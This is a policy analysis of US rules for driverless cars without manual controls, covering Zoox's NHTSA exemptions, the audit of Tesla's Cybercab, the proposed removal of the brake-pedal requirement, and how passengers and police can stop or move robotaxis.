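Carmakers mostly wanted NHTSA to remove the reference to a foot control. Some safety groups replied that NHTSA should write standards for the automation before it relaxed any others. This seems the better order, since a pedal gives some protection against bad software until a rule covers the software. NHTSA has been slow to do both. By December 2025 it had finished research on how 81 of its standards apply to new designs and was asking for comments again in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025).

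### The case for keeping the controls

The Center for Auto Safety (2019) gave the most thorough defence of manual controls in its response to the consultation. It wanted every driverless vehicle on public roads to have controls that any licensed driver could use and that had "absolute priority" over the automation. It argued that a manufacturer that left them out should have to prove the vehicle would be safe in every situation it might meet, including those it was not programmed for.

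The Center listed situations in which somebody would need to drive. A police officer may direct the car to break normal traffic rules, or to go around a crash to avoid a fire. Someone also has to drive it onto a car transporter, into an unmarked field used as a car park, or into a garage for repairs. The Center thought it "hopelessly naïve" to suppose that a vehicle would never face such a situation.

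It is right about that, though it misdescribes Level 4 as requiring human control whenever conditions are beyond what the system can handle. A Level 4 system has to reach a stable stop without help. The point holds anyway, because a car that has stopped safely in front of a fire station still has to move.

The Center also argued that manufacturers could cheat on the tests. NHTSA had suggested several ways to test a car without controls, including a special test mode, a plug-in controller, a simulation, and a similar car fitted with a wheel and pedals. The Center objected that none of these tests the car that people buy. A car's software can detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. If every car had ordinary controls, NHTSA could buy one anonymously and test it like any other. This is a good reason to distrust a test mode designed by the manufacturer, but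 a weaker reason to require a permanent steering wheel in every car, since NHTSA could also test a car by watching how it drives.

The demand for absolute priority is the hardest part to defend. Whoever sat at the steering wheel would have final authority over a car travelling at full speed, even if they were drunk or had no licence. The Center doesn't explain how the car would keep that authority from such a passenger or from a child.

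For people who can't drive, it proposed that somebody be able to control the car remotely. This addresses the objection that blind and disabled people had made in California, but it also weakens the case for requiring a steering wheel, because if a remote operator can safely move the car for a blind passenger, the same operator could do it for everyone else.

Google worried mostly about passengers interfering while the car is driving normally, whereas nearly all of the Center's examples involve a car that has stopped or is moving slowly. A control that works only at low speed, and only for someone with a key or a code, would meet most of the Center's needs without giving passengers the power that Google feared. The Center went partway towards such a design, since it was willing to accept controls that stay folded away until someone needs them.

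## Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab: two routes to a car without a steering wheel

Zoox and Tesla took different legal routes to charging for rides in cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox had a temporary exemption from the federal safety standards that its car does not meet. Tesla had no exemption and certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard, although the standard for brakes calls for a foot control.

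### Certification and exemptions in American law

Tesla could launch the Cybercab without NHTSA's approval because American manufacturers certify their own cars. But a company may not certify a car if it has reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, as Lambert explains in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

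In March 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to cars with no driver's seat. The new rule defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls an occupant can reach and use for continuous steering or speed control, and the driver's seat as the seat with immediate access to them. If a car has no such controls, the left front seat is a passenger seat, and the manufacturer has to protect its occupant like any other front passenger.

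A button for requesting a stop would probably not count as a driving control under this definition, since the passenger presses it once and the automation then stops the car.

The 2022 rule did not change the standards for brakes, lights and mirrors, though some news reports treated it as permission to sell cars without a steering wheel. NHTSA wrote at the time that further changes would "likely be necessary" before a company without an exemption could sell a car that only an ADS can drive, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

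The usual exemption comes under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. It lets a manufacturer sell vehicles that do not fully meet the standards, up to 2,500 in a 12-month period, according to WardsAuto. The manufacturer must satisfy one of four legal tests, and NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest.

General Motors asked for such an exemption before Zoox did. Its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, wanted to use the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, but never received permission, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. GM shelved the Origin in July 2024, citing the lower cost of adapting a Chevrolet Bolt and regulatory uncertainty about the Origin's unusual design. Cruise was also in trouble because one of its cars, which had a steering wheel, had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco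 street in October 2023.

### Zoox's self-certification and the demonstration exemption

Zoox first took the approach that Tesla took later, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its robotaxi as meeting all the standards. In its summary of the case, NHTSA (2025) called the company "an outlier in the industry" for not seeking an exemption. Published pictures suggested that the car might not comply, so in September 2022 the agency ordered Zoox to explain its certification, and in March 2023 it opened an audit. NHTSA inspected two of the cars, and in December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations.

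At first Zoox stood by its certification, as it told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in March 2025. It said its discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, which make sense for a human driver but not for its robotaxi. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told the newspaper that Zoox was willing to bend the rules to make progress.

In June 2025 Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption, which comes under a different section of the law from Part 555. NHTSA had historically used that section for imported vehicles, exempting 347 with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024. NHTSA granted Zoox's request on 4 August 2025 and closed the audit. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that its cars met all the standards. No court decided whether the original certification was lawful.

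NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to the demonstration exemption. Zoox could not earn money from fares. It could use the cars only on listed roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less in Foster City, San Francisco and the Las Vegas area, and could not use them in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 mph. At first it could run no more than 50 cars at once. A trained employee had to stay attentive at all times, ready to remotely make any car stop or pull over.

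Several conditions addressed the risk that a car would stop somewhere dangerous with nobody on board able to move it. Zoox had to have staff available to go to any car, take control and move it to a safe place. It also had to report each time a car that could not continue without help stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and any loss of connection to the control centre that lasted more than 15 seconds.

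### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, this was the first such exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle without manually operated driving controls. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 cars a year.

NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards. The table combines NHTSA's list with details from Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

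| Standard | Subject | What NHTSA waived |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | The defroster |
| FMVSS 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | The wipers |
| FMVSS 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Some lighting requirements |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and related requirements |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes | The manual brake control |
| FMVSS 201 | Impacts with the interior | Sun visors |
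| FMVSS 205 | Window glass | Some limits on abrasion and distortion |
| FMVSS 208 | Protection in a crash | The usual position of airbag warning labels |

The list doesn't include the steering wheel because no federal standard expressly requires one, as NHTSA told Google in 2016. Most of the waived requirements help a driver see out of the vehicle. The exemption from the crash-protection standard covers only where Zoox puts a label.

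Under the legal test that Zoox had to meet, NHTSA had to find that complying with these requirements would prevent the company from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Because the test is about overall safety, a manufacturer can make up for a missing feature with a better one elsewhere, and Zoox did not have to show that its car is safer without a brake pedal than with one.

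Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the systems in the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built robotaxis get official nod for paid operation in the US*. The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and none of them measures how well software drives, so exceeding them doesn't show that the Zoox drives well.

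NHTSA's conditions partly make up for this. Trained remote assistants must always be available, the cars may not run in bad weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases, send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and provide video after crashes. NHTSA can change or withdraw its permission and can order every car to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

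The agency uses documents called Operational Authorizations to set out where and how the cars may run, and it can widen these authorizations as the technology improves. It wants to use the data from Zoox to help write a national standard for automated driving.

### The argument over missing data

Kurdock, of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that Zoox had offered "lots of promises, lots of glossy language" instead of data showing its cars could drive safely on public roads (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*).

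NHTSA may have had good evidence for its decision in data that Kurdock could not see. Zoox filed nine appendices and later answered further questions about its software and operations, but asked the agency to keep parts of this material confidential. The public could read only redacted versions, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), so outsiders still can't check that evidence.

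Morrison publicly answered such concerns in general terms. He said that automated cars never drive drunk or distracted, and that NHTSA, which he called the "cop on the beat", had responded with investigations and recalls when robotaxis passed school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. He was promising to deal with problems once the cars are on the road, whereas Kurdock wanted evidence beforehand. The cap on numbers makes Morrison's approach easier to defend, because a mistake involving 2,500 cars does less harm than one involving a million.

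TTD, a federation of American transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject the application and write national rules for automated vehicles instead. It also wanted data on every significant malfunction and remote intervention. NHTSA granted the application, with reporting conditions that partly meet the request for data.

### The Cybercab and NHTSA's 21 questions

NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab, AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began charging for rides in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, though Tesla put only a small number into service at first. The agency wanted to know what process and technical data Tesla had used to certify the car, and to what extent Tesla had simply decided that some standards do not apply.

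An exemption could have covered those 1,000 cars, but Tesla hopes to make a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. That is 400 times the American cap. The cap will also be a problem for Zoox, since Amazon hopes to produce as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year. In July 2026 the US Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to lift such caps, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

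Asking for permission is also slow and uncertain. Zoox waited 11 months for its commercial exemption. When Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, Nevada allowed 10, according to The Next Web.

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Tesla is betting either that its interpretation of the rules will survive or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company had been open with NHTSA about its plans for years and saw the agency as a partner. When it announced the audit, NHTSA said it was working on eight rule changes, but that existing standards would remain in force until it finished.

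On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a set of 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. The agency asked how many cars Tesla had, and where, how fast and in what weather they could drive. It also asked how Tesla had tested the car against each of the standards, which standards Tesla considered inapplicable, and how it could legally sell the car without an exemption, given what the agency wrote in 2022.

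NHTSA also asked whether a passenger can use the touchscreen to set the car in motion, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla musí pod přísahou vysvětlit samocertifikaci cybercabu. Úřad položil 21 otázek*. The answer might matter under the 2022 definition of driving controls, because a screen that let someone steer and move the car continuously would be a lot like a steering wheel and pedals.

Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, if it fails to answer properly. These penalties are for obstructing the inquiry, and the order includes no claim that the car breaks the rules.

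Tesla asked for an extension until November, but NHTSA gave it only until 30 October, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab*. Tesla met that deadline and asked the agency to keep its answers confidential. The public version contains no information, as Rivers reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). By early December, NHTSA had not announced a finding.

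### Does the foot-brake rule apply to a car with no pedal?

Federal standard 135 says that a car's service brakes, the ones it normally uses to slow down, "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The Cybercab has service brakes but no pedal.

Lambert expects Tesla to argue that NHTSA never meant its rules for human-operated cars to cover one that does all the driving itself. A foot control lets a driver brake, and the Cybercab has no driver. This argument is reasonable as policy, because a pedal that nobody is allowed to press would not make anyone safer, and NHTSA said in 2019 that requiring manual controls in such a car would be an unnecessary expense.

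Some federal standards depend on whether a car has a driver. Since the 2022 rule, the crash-protection requirements for a driver's seat have applied only to cars that have one. But NHTSA changed the standards to make that exception, and it has not yet made one for brakes.

A company would struggle to argue that a car without a brake pedal meets the brake standard, which requires a foot control and has no exception for cars without a driver. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could not waive the "foot control" requirement by interpretation, even though it was willing to treat the software as the driver. According to Primary Ignition, the agency has also said publicly that a company could not certify a car without a foot brake to this standard. NHTSA has since proposed a new brake rule, which it would have less reason to do if the old one already allowed such cars.

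If the dispute reached a court, the judges would start from the wording too. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court case, American courts have deferred to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous. If this rule is clear, it requires a foot control, and if it is ambiguous, the court may defer to NHTSA, which seems to disagree with Tesla. So Tesla is probably wrong about the law, even if the requirement is pointless for its car.

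Tesla could have a different defence if it certified the cars with temporary controls attached. NHTSA asked whether the certification relied in any way on a steering wheel and pedals like those on some test Cybercabs and, if so, why Tesla could legally remove them afterwards. Federal law prohibits manufacturers from disabling equipment they installed to meet a standard. Auto.cz points out that the questions are not evidence that Tesla used temporary controls for certification.

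If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla would normally have to recall the cars and repair them, replace them or refund the buyers. It might be able to repair them by adding the missing controls. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the car could have a steering wheel and pedals if it had to, according to InsideEVs.

Tesla could still ask for an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a change that lets the agency exempt vehicles a company has already built, which it previously could not do under Part 555. But with an exemption, Tesla would face the cap it has been trying to avoid.

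### The Cybercab's reported crashes

Crash data that NHTSA released on 16 November 2026 include eight crashes involving Cybercabs. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, four happened in the driverless service and four in test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver.

All four driverless crashes happened in Austin at 5 mph or less, and nobody was hurt. In one, a vehicle backing out of a parking space hit a stationary Cybercab, and in another a pickup truck rear-ended one. A third Cybercab, with a passenger on board, drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb. The fourth, with a Tesla safety monitor on board, drove into a large, water-filled pothole in August, before the paid service began.

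The four test cars crashed in September with Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance switched on. One hit a passenger car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and the consequences are unknown. Crashes in Austin and in Lehi, Utah, caused minor injuries, and the fourth car was stationary on a highway in Tampa. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* notes that Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four crashes, so the public can't tell who was at fault. The public reports also don't show whether the drivers tried to intervene.

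Both crashes with injuries therefore involved cars with a steering wheel, but this does not show that the wheel made them more dangerous. The test cars used highways, while the driverless service kept mostly to slow streets and car parks. The crash counts also don't account for how far each group drove. If the driverless cars had covered 10,000 miles and the test cars a million, four crashes each would mean the driverless cars crashed 100 times as often per mile.

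The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, has the same complaint about robotaxi data in general. Most companies do not report their mileage, and there is no clear standard for which incidents they must report. Robotaxi companies also report many minor bumps that human drivers would not, which makes comparisons with ordinary cars unreliable.

In October, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January. That total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor and miles driven by test Cybercabs. Most of the miles must have been in Model Ys, which have steering wheels, because the Cybercab entered service only in September. The figure is therefore some evidence about how Tesla's software performs on easy roads, but almost none about the effect of removing the wheel.

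Crash data also omit the crashes that a test driver prevents by grabbing the wheel in time, and those that a passenger avoids causing by leaving it alone. To measure the wheel's effect, a company would have to run the same software on the same roads in cars with and without controls that passengers may use, then work out what would have happened without each intervention. Even for the four driverless crashes, it is not obvious whether a wheel would have made a difference. It would hardly have helped the two cars that other vehicles hit, and a stop button might have been enough for the two that were moving slowly through car parks.

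### Why the manufacturers leave the controls out

The clearest benefit of removing the controls is space. With no driver's seat, Zoox can fit two benches that face each other, and the car has no fixed front or back, so it can leave a narrow street without turning round. Tesla's Cybercab has two seats, and robotaxi companies generally keep passengers out of the driver's seat, so with a steering wheel it could carry only one person.

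Removing the controls should also save money on parts. This matters to Tesla because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised a price of about $30,000 or less, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. But a company has to spread the cost of designing a special vehicle over the vehicles it sells, so a low cap on sales makes a special design harder to justify. GM expected the adapted Bolt to cost much less per car than the Origin, even though the Bolt had controls that a robotaxi does not need.

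The manufacturers argue that removing the controls makes the car safer because nobody can misuse them. Drivers do misuse pedals. On 4 December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million older Teslas over sudden acceleration because it concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reproduces the decision. But a robotaxi passenger has much less reason than those drivers to touch a pedal.

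Removing the controls also stops children, drunk passengers and people without a licence from driving. A manufacturer could achieve much the same by locking or disconnecting the controls during a trip, so this is not necessarily a reason to leave them out. Zoox said in 2025 that its robotaxi "can never be operated by a human driver". But the demonstration exemption later that year allowed its staff to drive the cars by remote control for short recovery jobs, and required staff to have a way to move a stranded car.

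## The brake pedal and the passenger's power to stop a driverless car

The brake pedal requirement, which causes the Cybercab the most legal trouble, may soon change. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping it from federal standard 135 for cars that no human will ever drive. The proposal covers in some detail how such a car's brakes should work, but it doesn't settle how a passenger could stop the car.

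### What would change in the brake standard

The standard, which dates from 1995, requires a foot control for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The proposal would apply both requirements only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel, as Waymo's do, would also have to keep its brake pedal. The federal standards need no similar change for the accelerator because they don't require one, as Cannon reports in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026).

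In a car without manual controls, equipment on board would have to work the brakes, so the car could still brake if it lost its data connection. A company could also let its remote staff send a stop command, but the car could not rely on outside signals alone to brake.

The required stopping distances would stay the same. From 100 km/h, a car with cold brakes must stop within 70 metres, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. With hot brakes it must stop within 89 metres on at least one of two attempts. The measurement starts when a foot presses the brake pedal. For a car without a pedal, it would start when the software sends the command to brake, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles and Withdraws* (2026).

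Neither measurement includes the time it takes to notice a danger. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had working brakes, but its software applied them too late, which a test like this would not have caught. NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal doesn't cover whether a car brakes at the right moment. It began work on separate performance rules for automated driving in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

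Brakes are also harder to test without a pedal, because testers normally press it with a measured force. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, points out that the industry has not agreed which electronic command is equivalent to a driver stamping on the brake. NHTSA would rely on each manufacturer's specification.

Shete also asks what to do about hot brakes, which grip less for the same pressure. Software can compensate by applying more pressure, but the proposal doesn't say whether testers should leave this feature on. Leaving it on would show how the car brakes on the road, but it could hide the fact that the brakes are close to their limit.

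The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, so a manufacturer could use a mechanical lock on the drivetrain instead. The brake would still have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes and stay engaged without electrical power. These requirements matter because passengers would have no handbrake to pull if the car lost power on a hill.

### The warning light

At present the brake warning light must be visible only to the driver. In a car without manual controls, the proposal would require it to be visible from every seat. Some companies and others had told NHTSA that only the automated driving system needs to be alerted to a brake fault. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash 'Innovation' by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* reports that the agency tentatively disagrees because it thinks passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the car.

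A warning light for brake faults is sensible before a trip, when a passenger who sees it can get out. It is less useful during a trip, because the proposal would not require any control that passengers could use in response. A light is also no use to a blind passenger. NHTSA has asked whether phone notifications or alerts in the car would work better.

### Why NHTSA wants to drop the pedal

NHTSA's main safety argument is that a passenger might misuse a brake pedal, on purpose or by accident. Someone stretching their legs could hit the pedal and make the car brake hard on a motorway, or a drunk passenger could press it as a joke.

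Like Google's argument against a steering wheel, this argument is weaker against other ways of stopping the car. NHTSA seems to agree. In Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous*, the agency says it expects manufacturers to provide another way to stop the car, and that the method would probably vary between them. But the proposal doesn't require one. In a footnote, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or how the car should respond.

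For now, NHTSA plans to deal with the issue through its power to investigate and recall cars with safety defects, and later through the performance rules. But relying on recalls usually means waiting for evidence of a problem. The agency would also have to argue that a missing or slow stop button is a defect when no rule sets a standard for stop buttons.

The brake standard would not cover a stop button for passengers. AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration, notes that such a control would not count as part of the service or parking brakes. The 70-metre limit would therefore apply when the software brakes hard on its own, but not when a passenger presses the button.

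### Pedals, emergency stops and stop requests

A brake pedal lets a person vary how hard the car brakes. It works only while someone presses it, so if a passenger let go, the brakes would release and the software might drive on. Only the person sitting in front of it can use it, and in a Zoox, where passengers sit on facing benches, it isn't obvious who that should be.

An emergency stop would work like the one on a factory machine, so one press would be enough. The designer would decide in advance how hard the car brakes, so the passenger couldn't choose.

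After a stop request, the automation may drive on for a while to find a lay-by. This method is the safest of the three if the car is working properly, because the car can detect the traffic around it and the passenger may not be facing forwards. It is the least reliable if the car's software has gone wrong, because that software also has to carry out the request.

The choice also depends on who is riding. Philip Koopman asks on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2022), whether an eight-year-old travelling alone should be able to override the car's safety decisions. The example is realistic, since Zoox's exemption bars only children under eight from riding alone. Requiring a qualified adult on every trip would avoid the problem, but would revive the objection that blind and disabled people raised in California. A child can reasonably have a button to request that the car pull over, but a button that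 stops it suddenly on a motorway would be harder to justify.

### Stopping from 100 km/h

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, when a passenger presses a stop button. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, and its stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration.

| | Hard stop | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
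| Distance | 55 metres | 193 metres |
| Time | 4 seconds | 14 seconds |

In fast traffic, the main danger of the hard stop is a rear-end collision. Many drivers follow only one second behind the car ahead. If a driver following a robotaxi at that distance takes 1.5 seconds to react, they have to brake at only about 2.2 m/s² when the robotaxi stops gently. If it stops hard, they would have to brake at about 9.4 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road, so they would probably hit it.

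The gentle stop is also unsafe if it ends in a traffic lane. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019) describes stopping in the lane as an option in some circumstances. The car could switch on its hazard lights and wait for someone, such as the fleet operator, to let it continue. It could also warn passengers, on a screen or by voice, that other vehicles may be passing close by. If the car will be there for a while, it needs a way to stay still that works without power.

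If there is smoke in the cabin, the ten seconds between the two stops matter much more, because the passengers want to get out. They may also have noticed something the car hasn't detected, since its cameras and radar point mostly outwards. But a hard stop in the fast lane could mean they climb out into traffic, so the best response may still be to brake firmly while moving to the hard shoulder.

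In a tunnel, it may be best to keep driving. If the exit is 300 metres ahead, the car can reach it in 11 seconds at full speed, less time than the gentle stop takes. A passenger who feels ill or panics will almost certainly be better off outside the tunnel. But if the car is on fire in the middle of a long tunnel, waiting for the exit could be fatal.

When someone outside the car is threatening the passenger, the passenger wants the car to keep moving rather than stop. Stopping, or unlocking the doors after a stop, could be what the attacker wants. None of the three controls helps much if someone is standing in front of the car, since the software won't drive into them. A call button might do more, because a remote worker could call the police or send the car another way.

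In most of these cases the passenger can better judge whether to stop, while the car can better determine where to stop and how hard to brake. This favours a control that lets the passenger request a stop and indicate how urgent it is. If the car is malfunctioning, however, the passenger needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its automated driving system.

An immediate stop is also much less dangerous at low speed. At 15 km/h the hard stop takes just over a metre and the gentle one about four. A designer could make the same button stop the car at once in a car park and pull it over on a motorway, though passengers would need to know about the difference.

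### What robotaxi passengers can press

Several years before NHTSA's proposal, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies working on self-driving vehicles, published guidance on emergencies that passengers perceive. AVSC (2020) found no industry consensus on how to balance the passenger's control against the risk of doing something unexpected in traffic. The consortium still wanted passengers to have some control, partly to build public trust.

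The guidance recommends that every robotaxi in a fleet have an emergency stop, an emergency call feature, or both. As WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes them, the emergency stop brings the car to a controlled halt, after which the fleet's staff may restart it. The emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. Both features should be noticeably different from the controls for ordinary changes, such as a new destination.

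A robotaxi with only the call feature would satisfy this recommendation, although its passengers could stop it only by persuading someone else to do it. That depends on a working connection and on someone answering quickly. Explaining that there is smoke in the car also takes longer than pressing a button.

Edward Straub, the AVSC's director, compared these features to the stop and call buttons in a lift. He told ANSI (2020) that the public understands that people in a lift don't control it but can stop it and ask for help in an emergency. The comparison is only partly right, because most new American lifts keep their stop switch behind a lock. A better argument for the stop button is that a stopped car is easier to get out of than a lift between floors.

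Waymo has put stop buttons in its cars and its phone app, but according to Smiley, in *Going in circles*, none of them worked when Mike Johns's Waymo kept circling a car park. Smiley considers the buttons' failure more serious than the navigation fault, and also asks why Waymo's remote monitoring did not detect the problem.

Smiley didn't examine the car and doesn't know why the buttons failed. The signal may never have arrived. A phone app needs an internet connection, but Smiley argues that a button inside the car should work through a wire or a local wireless link. Alternatively, the car may have received the request but been unable to carry it out, because the software that couldn't leave the car park also couldn't find somewhere to pull over. In that case, a better connection wouldn't help, and the car would need a separate way to stop, much as a factory machine's emergency stop can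 cut the power when the motor controller has failed.

NHTSA's proposal would not necessarily prevent either failure. It would require that equipment in the car operate the brakes, but a manufacturer could apparently still route the passenger's request through a distant server first.

One case doesn't show how often stop buttons fail, and Johns's car was moving slowly. But few passengers will need the button, so a company could run the service for a long time without discovering that the button doesn't work in an emergency. Regular tests would help find such faults, as they do with fire alarms.

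### Should NHTSA settle the stop button first?

Several critics say NHTSA should not let manufacturers drop the brake pedal until it decides how passengers can stop the car. AAMVA asked the agency to set specific requirements for how the on-board brakes and the passenger's stop control would work together. AAMVA also wants driverless cars to keep an interior control that applies the brakes and takes priority in an emergency, and anyone who drives a car remotely to hold a suitable licence.

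AAMVA's main reason for keeping manual brakes is that emergency crews need to control the car. This is a weak argument for the pedal, since a brake can hold a car still but can't move it out of the way. The request for rules on stop controls is stronger, because a pedal is in much the same place in every car, whereas under the proposal each company could choose its own button, label and response. A passenger who uses three robotaxi companies might have to learn three systems, and would probably discover the differences only in an emergency.

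TTD (2026), the federation of transport unions that had opposed Zoox's exemption, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It repeated its call for national rules and argued that NHTSA should not adjust old ones to suit technology that nobody has adequately tested. It cited driverless cars that drove into construction zones and emergency scenes as evidence. It also said that some services, including public transport, will always need a human operator on board.

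TTD's members include people whose jobs driverless vehicles could replace and emergency workers who have to deal with the vehicles. The incidents TTD cites are real problems, but a brake pedal would have prevented few of them, because the car might have been empty and passengers aren't supposed to drive. They are better evidence that NHTSA needs to regulate the software.

Supporters see the pedal as an obstacle that no longer serves a purpose. Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles* reports that Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, praised the proposal as part of a growing federal policy framework. TTNews' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* quotes Morrison, the head of NHTSA, as saying in July that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a car designed never to have a human driver.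 Changing the standard would also free companies from the cap on exempted cars.

In *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA says it expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it has finished updating the standards. That would save time, but it would also end the conditions attached to the exemptions, such as Zoox's monthly reports, unless another rule imposed them.

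On the same day as the brake proposal, the agency withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more about their cars in return for possible exemptions. Crowell reports that NHTSA expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that most applicants would find the reporting too burdensome to be worthwhile, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory.

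The critics are right about the order, although NHTSA has a fair reason to be cautious about specifying how a car should respond. The best response varies with the speed, the traffic and the emergency, and American safety standards have to be objective enough for a laboratory to test. But that justifies leaving only the response open for now. NHTSA could still require a stop control that passengers in every seat can reach and find by touch, and that works without an internet connection. A laboratory could easily check these features, and companies could keep experimenting with what the car does next.

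The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, although TTNews had incorrectly reported in July that NHTSA had already removed the pedal requirement. NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August, at the request of the law firm Varnum (NHTSA, 2026). In the autumn, it also proposed dropping the requirement for manual indicator controls in cars without a driver, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

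## Police and firefighters who need to move a driverless car

At about 9 p.m. on 10 April 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped on a pedestrian crossing in downtown Nashville and stayed there. *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic* (Vince, 2026) describes police body camera footage of officers trying to get into the car while crowds walked around it. Eventually a window came down and one officer got in. He talked to a Waymo representative, who verified his identity, then drove the car out of the junction. Nashville police had moved another Waymo the month before.

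The officer knew how to use a steering wheel, but first he had to reach the company, get the car open and make sure the automation was off. With the automation on, the car might have set off while he was climbing in. Waymo's (2024) guide for Californian emergency crews has separate pages on making sure the car will not drive itself, working the gear selector and parking brake, and disabling autonomous mode. According to WardsAuto, Waymo's staff can confirm that the car won't move and explain how to take manual control.

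These steps can go quickly. Around 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a rider in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. An officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The Texas Tribune reports that the officer took over the car and drove it into a nearby garage within a minute and a half of arriving. That doesn't include any time the ambulance was stuck before the officer arrived.

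### Moving a car without a steering wheel

Police can reach Zoox by telephone or through an audio link on the car's doors, but they can't drive the car. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's remote operators or its support team at the scene can turn off autonomous mode. Emergency workers at a training session in Las Vegas asked whether they could shut the car off themselves and were told "not yet", according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which quotes the Washington Post.

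If the car still works, Zoox's staff can tell it where to go. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, braked hard and stopped. A remote employee told it to reverse, and emergency workers then closed off the area with cones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled its whole fleet because the cars might not detect heavy smoke and could get in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

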